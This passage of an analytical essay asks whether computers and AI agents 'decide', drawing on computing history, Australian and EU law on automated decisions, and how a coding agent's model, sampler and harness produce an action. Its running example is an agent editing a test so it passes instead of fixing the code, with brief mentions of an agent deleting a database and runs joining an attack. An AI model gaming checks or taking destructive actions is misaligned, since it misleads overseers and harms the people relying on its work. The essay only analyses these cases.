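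Microbiologists also speak of decisions. When a virus called lambda infects a bacterium, it either makes copies of itself and bursts the cell or inserts its DNA into the bacterium's and lies dormant. Microbiologists call this the virus's "decision", though none of them thinks that a virus deliberates. In neuroscience, a much-cited review by Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen, *The Neural Basis of Decision Making* (2007), defined a decision as a deliberative process that ends in commitment to a proposition. They had in mind cases such as a monkey judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting, where neurons build up evidence for perhaps a second before the animal responds. Their usage is a less convenient precedent than the microbiologists', because they were trying to explain how a brain does something mental.

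### Objections from inside computing

Some of the sharpest complaints about this vocabulary came from computer scientists. In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of programming methods, called anthropomorphic language about computing systems "a symptom of professional immaturity". He developed the point in a 1988 lecture, *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science*. He had heard programs described as wanting, knowing and believing things, and found that such talk caused avoidable confusion every time. He argued that because people exist in time, someone who pictures a program as a person will try to follow what it does from moment to moment. Dijkstra wanted programmers to treat a program as a formula and prove that every possible run has the right result.

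Dijkstra also wanted to replace the word "bug" with "error", because "bug" makes it sound as if the fault crept in by itself, when the programmer put it there. The same complaint applies to "the agent decided to delete the database" if the sentence hides the fact that an engineer gave the agent permission. Dijkstra's remedy is harder to apply to language models, because nobody can yet prove which commands a large model will output in every situation. Anyone who wants to predict the model's behaviour needs some other description, and a description in mental terms is an obvious candidate.

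Drew McDermott, an AI researcher worried about his own field, admitted in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that AI had always been on the border of respectability. He called labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" for parts of a program "wishful mnemonics". In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who uses them is begging the question "until proven innocent", and that the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. One of his targets was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program by Simon and Newell. He thought it would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

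This criticism does not apply to Unity's `RequestDecision()` if "decision" is used in the selection sense. If Unity renamed the function `G0034()`, a developer could still find out that it leads to the selection of an action from those available, which is all that sense requires. The original name would be a wishful mnemonic if Unity offered it as evidence that its game characters weigh consequences. "UNDERSTAND" is harder to defend, because nobody has agreed on a minimal sense of understanding that a program's main loop would satisfy.

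More recently, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner has urged his colleagues to call the products of reinforcement learning "policies" instead of "agents". He wants to know which kinds of training produce systems that plan and pursue goals, and he compares calling every trained network an agent at the outset to a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal". Researchers were already using the word "agent" in 1995, before modern deep learning, so they cannot have chosen it based on evidence about what today's training methods produce. Turner does lean towards thinking that reinforcement learning helps to turn a model's existing abilities into goal pursuit, but he had to argue himself out of believing this merely because of the word "agent".

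Among the readers who objected, one thought that changing such a common term would take far too much effort, and that it was enough to keep saying that a reinforcement-learning agent may be only a bundle of reactions. Turner answered that each reader could switch without waiting for the rest of the field. The same critic pointed out that "policy" is ambiguous too. The game-playing program AlphaZero contains a "policy network" but chooses its moves by using that network to help search possible continuations, and people may disagree about whether to call the whole process a policy.

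Another reader thought that calling a policy an agent confuses two kinds of thing, because there is an agent only once someone connects the policy to a program that draws an output and carries it out in a game or a robot. This reader also suggested that treating the connected system as an agent can help predict its behaviour, without implying that the policy does any planning.

That distinction also applies to the model and harness of a language-model agent. But Turner's proposal would not settle whether such systems decide, because Unity already calls the relevant part a "policy", and its policies make decisions.

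### McCarthy's conditions

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, took the opposite view from Dijkstra. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) wrote that it is *legitimate* to say a machine believes, wants or intends something when the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The statement is *useful* when it helps us understand how the machine is built, what it has done or will do, or how to repair or improve it.

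Ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine can be legitimate without being much use. McCarthy credited a thermostat with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and with the goal that it should be all right. He admitted that this was partly a provocation, since anyone can understand a thermostat without such talk. His own heating system was a better case, because each description of what might be wrong pointed to a different part for the plumber to inspect. When the upstairs rooms got too hot, he asked whether one thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or another wrongly believed that the water was cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, which meant that a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't".

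McCarthy also restricted which beliefs one may ascribe to a machine. They should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly as new information comes in, and explain the machine's behaviour on the assumption that it does what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets of beliefs explain the behaviour equally well, the smaller set is better, so one would ascribe no beliefs to a stone.

McCarthy did not define "decide", but some of his other definitions come close to it. He called an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. He called an action free if the machine would not have performed it had it believed "I shouldn't do X now" instead of "I should do X now". Applying either test requires a theory of the machine in which one intention or belief can change while everything else stays the same. McCarthy accepted that such theories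 are approximate and that a concept like deliberate action may seem to vanish when we look at the machine too closely. He gave the example of two ski instructors who watch a film and agree that a pupil would not have fallen if he had bent his knees. The question has a definite answer within the theory of skiing they share.

He considered saying that a machine intends an action when it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise, but he made this only one condition among others. He also mentioned the philosopher David Armstrong's stricter requirement of a commitment to do the thing "one way or another". Armstrong's version is the closest to the commitment sense, because a machine could hold both beliefs and still give up at the first obstacle.

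McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, restated the position for general readers. Anthropomorphism is a good idea, he wrote, when it says something that "cannot as conveniently be said some other way". A customer may say that a cash machine "knows" there is no money in his account, because treating it as if it knew will help him get cash in future. Someone who shouts "This terminal hates me!" and hits it has learned nothing about the terminal. McCarthy would say that a machine is "trying" to do something when it has several ways of reaching a goal, perhaps including some we don't know about, so we cannot describe its behaviour by listing the steps in advance.

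McCarthy meant mental words such as "think" and "believe" literally, though he thought each word implied very little. In *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), he asked himself whether machines think and answered, "Yes, but not much at present." In *Machinery of the Mind*, the journalist George Johnson likewise reported that for McCarthy and his colleagues the comparison between computers and brains was more than a metaphor. It is therefore a mistake to cite McCarthy as evidence that computer scientists used mental words without meaning them. On his account, a thermostat that believes the room is cold does not understand what "cold" means or know that it is a thermostat.

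### What the history can prove

The history shows that "decide" has an established sense that applies to machines. Simon spelled out that sense for people in 1947, and programmers have used it of software for decades. A critic who calls "the agent decided" a misuse of language, whatever the speaker meant, is therefore wrong. But the precedents mostly support the selection sense, so they cannot show that an agent compared results or formed an intention. McCarthy's work supports stronger claims, but only about machines that meet his conditions.

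The history also does not show that listeners understand the word as specialists do. Hartree worried about this in 1946, and some early evidence suggests he had reason to. Robert Lee, a researcher at IBM, reported in 1970 on interviews with about 3,000 Americans. He found two largely independent beliefs, one that computers were useful tools and the other that they were somewhat autonomous machines that could do the work of human thinking. His study did not test the verb "decide", but it suggests that many people were ready to take such a verb literally.

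LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, think that the gap between how specialists and the public understand a word can also benefit the speaker. They coin the word "glosslighting" for using a familiar term in a narrow technical sense while benefiting from its everyday associations. If someone objects, the speaker can retreat to the technical definition. "Agent" is one of their examples. They stress that a sincere speaker's words can have the same effect without any intent to deceive.

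Disclaimers are easily lost. The researchers who popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'". But their paper's title says the method "Elicits Reasoning", with no quotation marks around "reasoning". Turing's "so to speak" is as easy to drop. These examples show how the words spread, but measuring what readers take from them would need experiments.

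One response is to use plainer words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's advice to replace "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". The equivalent for the coding agent would be "the agent's output contained a command to edit the test". This avoids suggesting a mind, but it also leaves out that the agent could have repaired the code or asked the programmer instead, which "decided" conveys even in its weakest sense.

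Whether readers understand the weak sense depends largely on what other information they have. A developer who reads that "the Policy makes a decision" can look up the function and see what it returns, but a newspaper reader told that an agent decided to delete a company's database can rely only on the everyday meaning.

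## What counts as a decision in law when a computer produces it?

Officials send out many letters, but only some contain decisions. A person can usually ask a court to review a decision, and the official who made it often cannot remake it. Judges and legislators therefore need to define what counts as a decision. Computers have made this harder, because a program can produce a letter that looks like a decision when no official has considered its contents.

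### A letter that nobody read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia considered what counts in law as a decision when a computer produces it. The dispute was about interest on a tax debt. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed A$1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

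The two men spoke by telephone in early December and understood their agreement differently. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing to show his bank. Celantano's note of the call recorded that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest.

Celantano then entered details into a computer template for bulk letters. The software generated a letter in the name of a deputy commissioner, and it went out on 8 December without Celantano having read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept "a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was about $318,000 less than the debt. Celantano could not explain afterwards how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. Relying on the letter, Pintarich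 borrowed the money and paid on the last day.

The office kept charging interest. After twice refusing a full waiver, it waived part of the sum in May 2016. Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived nearly all of it, and both sides accepted that the office could not decide the matter twice. So the case depended on whether anyone had decided to waive the interest in December 2014.

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. They still ruled against him because, in their view, a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano, the only official considering the request, had reached no conclusion about the interest. He mistakenly believed that he had no authority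 to waive more than $75,000, which helps explain why he had left the question open. He had concluded that Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay, so on the majority's view the letter expressed a decision about timing but not about interest.

The majority took their test, which has two parts, a mental process and an outward act, from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed his ruling and handed it to the registry staff, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. The judge had to rule on whether the arguments had come too late. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the case was about the outward act, and the judge did not need to examine the mental process. The majority in Pintarich's case used the part of the test about the mental process.

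Pintarich's lawyer relied on a case in which two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day, and the local council granted one application. The court held that the council had thereby refused the other, even if nobody there had considered refusing it. The majority in Pintarich answered that the polo case concerned a different issue, whether a right of review existed, and accepted that their test might not suit every issue. They also conceded that their result might seem unfair and might leave people less able to rely on official letters, but they thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often. They would not let Pintarich argue so late that the letter was a contract or a promise the office had to keep. Those arguments are closer to the one that a customer later won against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice.

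### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr agreed about what the letter meant, but he would have ruled for Pintarich. He accepted that deciding usually involves reaching a conclusion and then announcing it, but he objected to treating the usual case as a requirement. He would ask whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had the job of answering the request and the authority to grant it, and in Kerr's view an official in that position cannot disown a letter because he had something else in mind.

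Kerr compared the letter with one that an officer dictates, gets back with a mistake in it and signs without checking, which he thought would also be a decision. He pointed out that a court's order is a decision even if it fails to express what the judges intended, and that courts have a procedure for correcting such slips. But he accepted that some documents would not qualify, such as a tax demand sent by a dog catcher, which people could safely ignore.

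The majority could reply that recording a conclusion wrongly differs from not having reached one. A judge who signs an order with the wrong figure has at least settled who won. The tax statute allowed a waiver only if an official was satisfied on certain points, such as whether it would be fair, and Celantano had not reached a conclusion on them. On Kerr's approach, this would more naturally make the waiver a flawed decision that might be set aside. He noted that the tax office had chosen to argue only that there had been no decision, and not that the letter was an invalid one.

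Kerr also thought automation was making the usual description outdated. Government departments were already using automated systems for bulk decisions, with people involved only when someone asked for a review. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" and has to cover decisions made without human mental input.

These remarks support the view that computers decide, but they have limited weight because they come from a dissent, which later courts do not have to follow, and because Kerr could have reached his result without them. He treated Celantano as the decider, who "did not make the decision he intended to make". The template software may not have decided anything even in the selection sense, since there was no evidence that it selected between waiving the interest and leaving it in place.

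Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls this a missed opportunity. She doubts that cases like Pintarich's will stay rare, because government agencies are automating more of their work, and faults in code or data are likely to produce more letters that no official intended.

### Statutes that say whose decision it is

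Legislators can avoid an argument about mental processes by stating in advance whose decision a computer's output counts as. Kerr mentioned a 2011 statute on business name registration that lets a computer program make decisions that count as a government agency's. Huggins reports that by July 2017 a journalist had counted 29 provisions that let computers make decisions on behalf of officials at 11 federal agencies.

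Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 allows the minister to arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions that migration law assigns to the minister. The minister is then "taken to have" made whatever decision a program made. Lawyers call this a deeming provision, a rule that treats something as true for legal purposes whether or not it is true. When a program grants a visa, the minister has therefore granted it in law, even if she was unaware of it at the time.

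The section treats one decision as made twice, by the program in something like the selection sense and by the minister in the accountability sense. The majority's test in Pintarich's case cannot define "decision" here, because if every decision needed a mental process in an official, a program could never make one and there would be nothing to attribute to the minister. The section and the test can coexist because the majority left room for issues to which their test does not apply.

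According to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (last updated March 2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the Australian government's bills, a system needs "express legislative authority" to make an administrative decision under legislation. OPC also uses "automated decision making" for systems that recommend a decision, summarise a file or match data for an official who then decides. So a department can truthfully report that it uses automated decision-making even when a person makes every decision. The note is a starting point for officials preparing legislation, and OPC does not present it as official policy or a full statement of the law.

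OPC separates decisions that follow from objective criteria from those that call for judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence. Parliamentary committees look closely at any proposal to automate the second kind. One of their concerns is that a program will apply fixed criteria to cases that officials ought to judge one by one. The bank's threshold program in the earlier example applies a fixed criterion, since it compares a probability with a number that an engineer typed in. A deeming provision could make that program's output count as an official's decision, even though the program does not weigh any considerations.

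The note also requires the provision to nominate, by position or title, a human being who has "ultimate responsibility" for the decision. Yet OPC's list of usual nominees includes "the entity itself" where an agency has its own legal personality, and an agency is not a human being. A nominated human may also know nothing about the case. In 2023, a royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended a general legal framework. Australia still lacks one, according to *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), in which Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, describes the bill she introduced in September. Chaney writes that for most of a year an algorithm had "the final say" on older Australians' aged-care funding, and no human could override its mistakes. In high-risk cases, her bill would require human oversight and a power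 to override, which naming a responsible official doesn't by itself give anyone.

### A credit score as a decision

European data-protection law puts more emphasis on how a decision affects the person subject to it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but that person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

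The GDPR does not define "decision", so the Court of Justice of the European Union had to interpret the word in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a loan application, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

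The Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say it hadn't made one, and the bank couldn't explain the formula because it had never seen it.

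In decision theory, a credit score resembles the estimate p in the bank's fraud software, and the decision is the action the bank takes after seeing it. The Court of Justice instead treated the production of the score as the decision, because the bank's own step had become close to automatic. This protects applicants, but it also means that the same calculation can have two legal descriptions. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. The first refuses everyone below a certain number, and the second treats the score as one item in a long interview. SCHUFA has then made a decision in the first case and supplied information in the second, though it may not know how either bank used the score.

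In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court considered how such scores must be explained. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, but they suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. Such an explanation describes how outputs vary with inputs, so two programs that work differently inside could have the same explanation.

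The word "solely" is a weak point in laws of this type, because a company might try to avoid them by having an employee approve each output. South Africa has a similar rule for decisions based on automated profiles, and Legal 500's *Why POPIA’s Section 71 Matters For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns companies there that a nominal human review may not exempt them. The warning would also apply to an official who approves every recommendation without reading it. She would be the decider in the accountability sense even though the program settled the outcome.

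### Australia's new duty to disclose

Many people do not know when a computer has produced a decision about them. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, reviewed 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they were doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. From 10 December 2026, the OAIC will also oversee a wider disclosure duty that applies to businesses as well as government.

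OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a consultation paper from May, sets out the three conditions for the duty:

- A computer program makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to it, because an organisation has "arranged for" this.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly.
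- The program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation must then describe such decisions in its privacy policy, but it doesn't have to notify the people affected or give them a way to contest the result. Western Australia's law, in force since July 2026, requires the bodies it covers to notify people of significant automated decisions and to let them ask for human intervention.

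Under the new provisions, making a decision includes "refusing or failing to make a decision". Read literally, this could cover a program that stalls and leaves a housing application unanswered. That program has selected nothing, so the legal meaning may be even weaker than the selection sense.

In May, the OAIC gathered definitions of "decision" from other laws and asked the public for comments, but didn't offer its own definition. One Australian statute's list of decisions ends with "doing or refusing to do any other act or thing". The word is narrower in judicial review, where a decision usually has to be final and settle some issue in practice. In the EU, a decision may include "a measure" that evaluates personal aspects of someone. The OAIC's list leaves out the mental process that the majority required in Pintarich's case, which would be a strange requirement in a law about what computer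 programs do.

In an invented case in the paper, an engineering firm advertises graduate jobs on a website whose algorithm uses gender to pick an audience. Most of the firm's engineers are men, so the site promotes the advertisement to male graduates, and Rafqa, a female graduate, never receives it. OAIC asks whether that should count as a decision. The explanatory memorandum to the legislation suggests it should, since it gives targeted advertising that limits access to jobs as an example of something that may affect people significantly. The polo case also slightly supports this view, because it shows that choosing one party can amount to refusing another. But only one polo tournament could take place on the beach that day, whereas the website could have shown the advertisement to everybody.

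Organisations are more likely to argue about programs that help a person decide. In the paper's spreadsheet example, a formula scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. If the score is a key factor in whom staff call first, the formula is substantially and directly related to that decision. A formula that only calculates a caller's age from a date of birth may be directly related to the decision, but it is not substantially related. OAIC left open a harder case, in which a chatbot summarises each applicant's file and recommends an answer before staff at an aged-care agency make the final decision.

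The regulator published its guidance on 30 September. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) describes the duty as covering programs that "make or inform" significant decisions. According to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026), the output of a generative AI tool will generally fall within the duty when someone uses it in such a decision, unless people exercise extensive oversight and control. On that approach, the aged-care agency would probably have to disclose its chatbot if staff mostly followed its recommendations. Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) says that an employer who merely permits staff to use a chat tool to draft the assessments that determine promotions has "arranged for" a program to take part in a decision. The guidance is not strictly binding, as Legal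 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) notes, so a court could read the provisions differently.

### Do regulators write as if machines think?

In the job-advertisement case, the OAIC writes that the website promotes the job to candidates "it thinks are best suited". Critics of anthropomorphic language can fairly object when regulators, who ought to be careful with words, describe AI systems in cognitive terms. Readers may take the regulator to have found that such systems have thoughts.

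The complaint is right about OAIC's example but does not apply to the legal definition. If we delete "thinks" from the example, the website still uses gender to rank candidates and Rafqa still misses the advertisement. The three conditions for disclosure mention a program, personal information and an effect on somebody, and a spreadsheet formula can satisfy them. The complaint does not apply to the GDPR either, because the operative phrase there is "automated processing".

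The complaint has more force against the EU's AI Act. Its definition covers a machine-based system that, for "explicit or implicit objectives", "infers" from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A recital explains that inference means the process of obtaining outputs and the capability to derive models or algorithms from data, which a trained spam filter can do without believing anything about an email. But people also infer things and have objectives, so a reader of the definition could easily suppose that the legislators found reasoning in these systems.

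The AI Act lists decisions among the outputs a system can generate, alongside predictions and recommendations. But Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation in certain high-risk cases, concerns a decision that the deployer, the organisation using the system, takes "on the basis of the output". A company that cited the list of outputs to show that its AI system, and not the company, made a decision would be ignoring Article 86.

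### The same program under different laws

The law can define a decision by its effect on someone, by an official's mental process, or by deeming it to be a named person's act. A program's output can therefore start or stop counting as a decision without any change to the program's code. A credit score becomes a decision when a bank starts to follow it closely, and a visa program's outputs would stop counting as the minister's decisions if parliament repealed the section that treats them that way.

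Two programs can also have the same legal status even though they work differently. In the earlier example of the bank's fraud software, the calculator compares expected losses and the threshold program does not. Both block the same payments, so a test based on effects would treat them alike, as would a deeming provision. The mental-process test does consider how a conclusion was reached, but in Pintarich's case the judges applied it to a person, Celantano. They studied his notes and testimony, and had no evidence even of which template he had used. A court that wanted to apply the test to an AI agent would first have to say what it means for a program to reach a conclusion, which the majority had no reason to consider.

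A legal finding that there was no decision is just as uninformative about the machine. When the coding agent edits the programmer's test, it uses no personal information and affects nobody's legal rights, so neither Article 22 nor the Australian duty applies. The agent may still have selected the edit over a repair, and it may or may not have compared the results of the two. To find out, someone would have to examine the model and the harness.

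## How does a language-model agent arrive at an action?

The coding agent that edited the test consists of a model that computes probabilities, a sampling step that draws tokens, and a harness that runs commands. None of them produced the edit alone. Following one action from the prompt to the changed file helps when asking which of them decided anything.

### One pass through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps for Codex, the coding agent he works on at OpenAI. Codex first assembles a prompt that contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a list of folders that commands may change, rules for when to ask the user's permission, the name of the current folder, and, last, the user's message.

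In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model outputs a call to the `shell` tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool call.

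Codex resends the full history with each request, so the server does not need to store the conversation. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which could leave out something the programmer said at the start.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour for its Claude models: "The model never runs anything on its own." A sample session in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* closely resembles the coding example. The prompt is "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Claude first calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then opens the code file and the test file, edits the code file, and runs the tests again. They all pass, and Claude outputs a closing message. It could have used the same editing tool on the test file. The log records the calls Claude made, but not how likely it was to edit the test file instead.

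Anthropic wrote in older documentation that "Claude decides to use a tool" and that the stop reason signals "Claude's intent". The stop reason is a label the harness reads to find out why the model's output ended, in this case because it contained a tool call. The label shows that the model requested a tool, but it isn't evidence that the model had an intention in the commitment sense.

### From scores to an action

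At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities.

Suppose, unrealistically, that a single token determines the coding agent's action. The scores are 2 for repairing the code, 1 for editing the test and 0 for asking the programmer. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the first row of the table.

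| Temperature | Repair the code | Edit the test | Ask the programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the agent would edit the test in about a quarter of runs from the same prompt. An investigator with a single log can't tell whether the edit had a probability of 0.24 or 0.99.

A token's score measures how likely the token is to come next, not the utility of the action it leads to. Training can make actions with good results more likely, but it can also favour a familiar format. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, and that Claude therefore calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing.

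The scores also behave differently from utilities. In the earlier example, doubling both of the bank's losses changed none of its software's decisions, but doubling the scores 2, 1 and 0 cuts the probability of a test edit from 0.24 to 0.12, just as halving the temperature would. The model might still compare expected results while calculating the scores, but finding out would take evidence from inside the model.

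A real tool call is usually many tokens long, and different sequences of tokens can amount to the same action. The coding agent could change the test with a file editor or with a shell command, for example. The probability of action a in context c is therefore a sum over every sequence y that the harness reads as that action:

P(a|c) = Σ over y read as a of [ p(y₁|c) × p(y₂|c,y₁) × p(y₃|c,y₁,y₂) × … ]

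The product in brackets is the probability of one complete sequence. To see how this works, suppose that the model picks a tool and then a file. It picks the editor with probability 0.40, the shell with probability 0.35 and a question to the programmer with probability 0.25. After picking the editor, it names the test file with probability 0.55 and the code file with probability 0.45. After picking the shell, those probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. The totals are:

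- Edit the test: 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.255
- Repair the code: 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.495
- Ask the programmer: 0.25

The agent is nearly twice as likely to repair the code as to edit the test. But if an engineer lowers the temperature to near 0, so that the sampler always takes the most probable next token, the agent will pick the editor, then the test file, and edit the test every time. A low temperature makes an agent more predictable, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent takes the action that was most probable overall.

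The sum also covers any text the model might write before the call. If the chain of thought contains "I'll update the expected value", the model usually becomes much more likely to edit the test. Such text may or may not describe the real cause of the action.

### How well does this fit decision theory?

The loop maps fairly easily onto the terms of reinforcement learning.

| Term | In a language-model agent |
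|---|---|
| State | The prompt, including earlier tool calls and their results |
| Options | Whatever the model can output and the harness can carry out |
| Policy | The model, the sampling settings and the harness's rules for reading the output |
| Action | The resulting tool call or message |

With its settings fixed, a model gives each possible output the same probability every time it receives the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. A language-model agent therefore has a policy in the technical sense, and a randomised one if the temperature is above 0. But the prompt describes only part of the world. If a colleague changes the test file after the agent has opened it, the prompt still contains the old version.

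The agent's options are also harder to identify than those of the bank's software, which could allow a payment or block it, because a shell tool accepts any command. The person describing the coding example supplied its three options, and the agent never received them as a list. Anyone who says the agent selected among them has to show that each was available.

Whether an agent could have asked the programmer a question depends on both the harness and the model. Anthropic's toolkit includes a tool for asking the user a question, but a developer can block it. In Codex, the closing message can be a question. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 0, so in principle the model could output almost any command. But if it would have asked the programmer only once in a billion runs, it would be odd to say that asking was available. The selection sense doesn't specify exactly how probable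 an option must be to count as available, so a careful report would estimate the probability.

The harness can also block a tool call or alter it before it runs. In Anthropic's toolkit, developers do this by writing functions called hooks. When the harness blocks a call, it returns a rejection message to Claude, which typically tries something else or reports that it couldn't proceed.

Suppose a simpler harness discards every test edit and draws again from the same scores. In the one-token example at temperature 1, the whole system then repairs the code with probability 0.67/0.76, or 0.88, and asks the programmer with probability 0.12. It never edits the test, though the model still outputs a test edit in 24% of first draws. "The agent never decides to edit tests" is therefore true only if "the agent" means the model and harness together.

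### What does "the agent" refer to?

Engineers use "the agent" for different parts of this system. Bolin calls the harness "our agent" and writes that the model requests tool calls for the agent to perform. He also writes that an agent "could decide to make hundreds of tool calls", although he describes those requests as coming from the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the model and harness together.

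In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", after collecting 211 definitions from people on Twitter. His definition doesn't specify who sets the goal, because one model can now set it for another. According to *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), an agent typically comes into being when a prompt states what it is and what it is for. On that view, the same model and harness with a different prompt could be a different agent.

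Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the observer makes. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to those goals. To apply this definition, an observer must choose where to draw the system's boundary, which causal variables to consider, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes count as adaptation. They call these four choices together a reference frame.

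One of their examples is a learning program that uses a neural network. An observer could draw its boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. A similar choice arises for the coding agent. If the boundary includes the sampler, the agent outputs a single action, and in the selection sense it decided to edit the test. If the sampler is outside, the agent outputs the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 every time, and the sampler, as part of its environment, picks the action. This leaves open whether a random draw can count as choosing.

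Whether the agent counts as adapting also depends on the choice of frame. The model's weights usually stay the same during a task, so the model is a fixed function from prompts to probabilities. But a rejection message changes the prompt, and the run then behaves differently. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent partly as something that uses feedback to adapt its policy. A run meets this condition if responding differently to a new prompt counts as adaptation, but not if the function itself has to change.

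A critic could reply that people who draw different boundaries are talking about different things. Two surveyors may give different heights for a tower because only one includes the mast, but this doesn't make height a matter of opinion. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may seem a special case, but argue that the other three conditions also depend on a frame.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong for an incident report, because the report's purpose narrows the choice. An engineer who wants to prevent test edits has good reason to treat the model, sampler and harness separately, since she can change the sampling settings and the harness more easily than the model. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice, but leave open which principles are defensible.

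### The model, the run and the character

Philosophers have asked which entity, if any, has the mental states that people ascribe to a language model. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the candidates. Anyone who says that an agent decided has to choose among the same candidates, even if they don't believe that any of them has a mind.

The simplest candidate for what decides is the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights. But it behaves very differently from one conversation to another. In the Hugging Face incident, some runs of the same model refused to take part, so "the model decided to attack" leaves out the runs that refused. Sentences about the model are better suited to describing tendencies, such as how often it edits tests across many runs.

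The hardware is a worse candidate. A service may process successive steps of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

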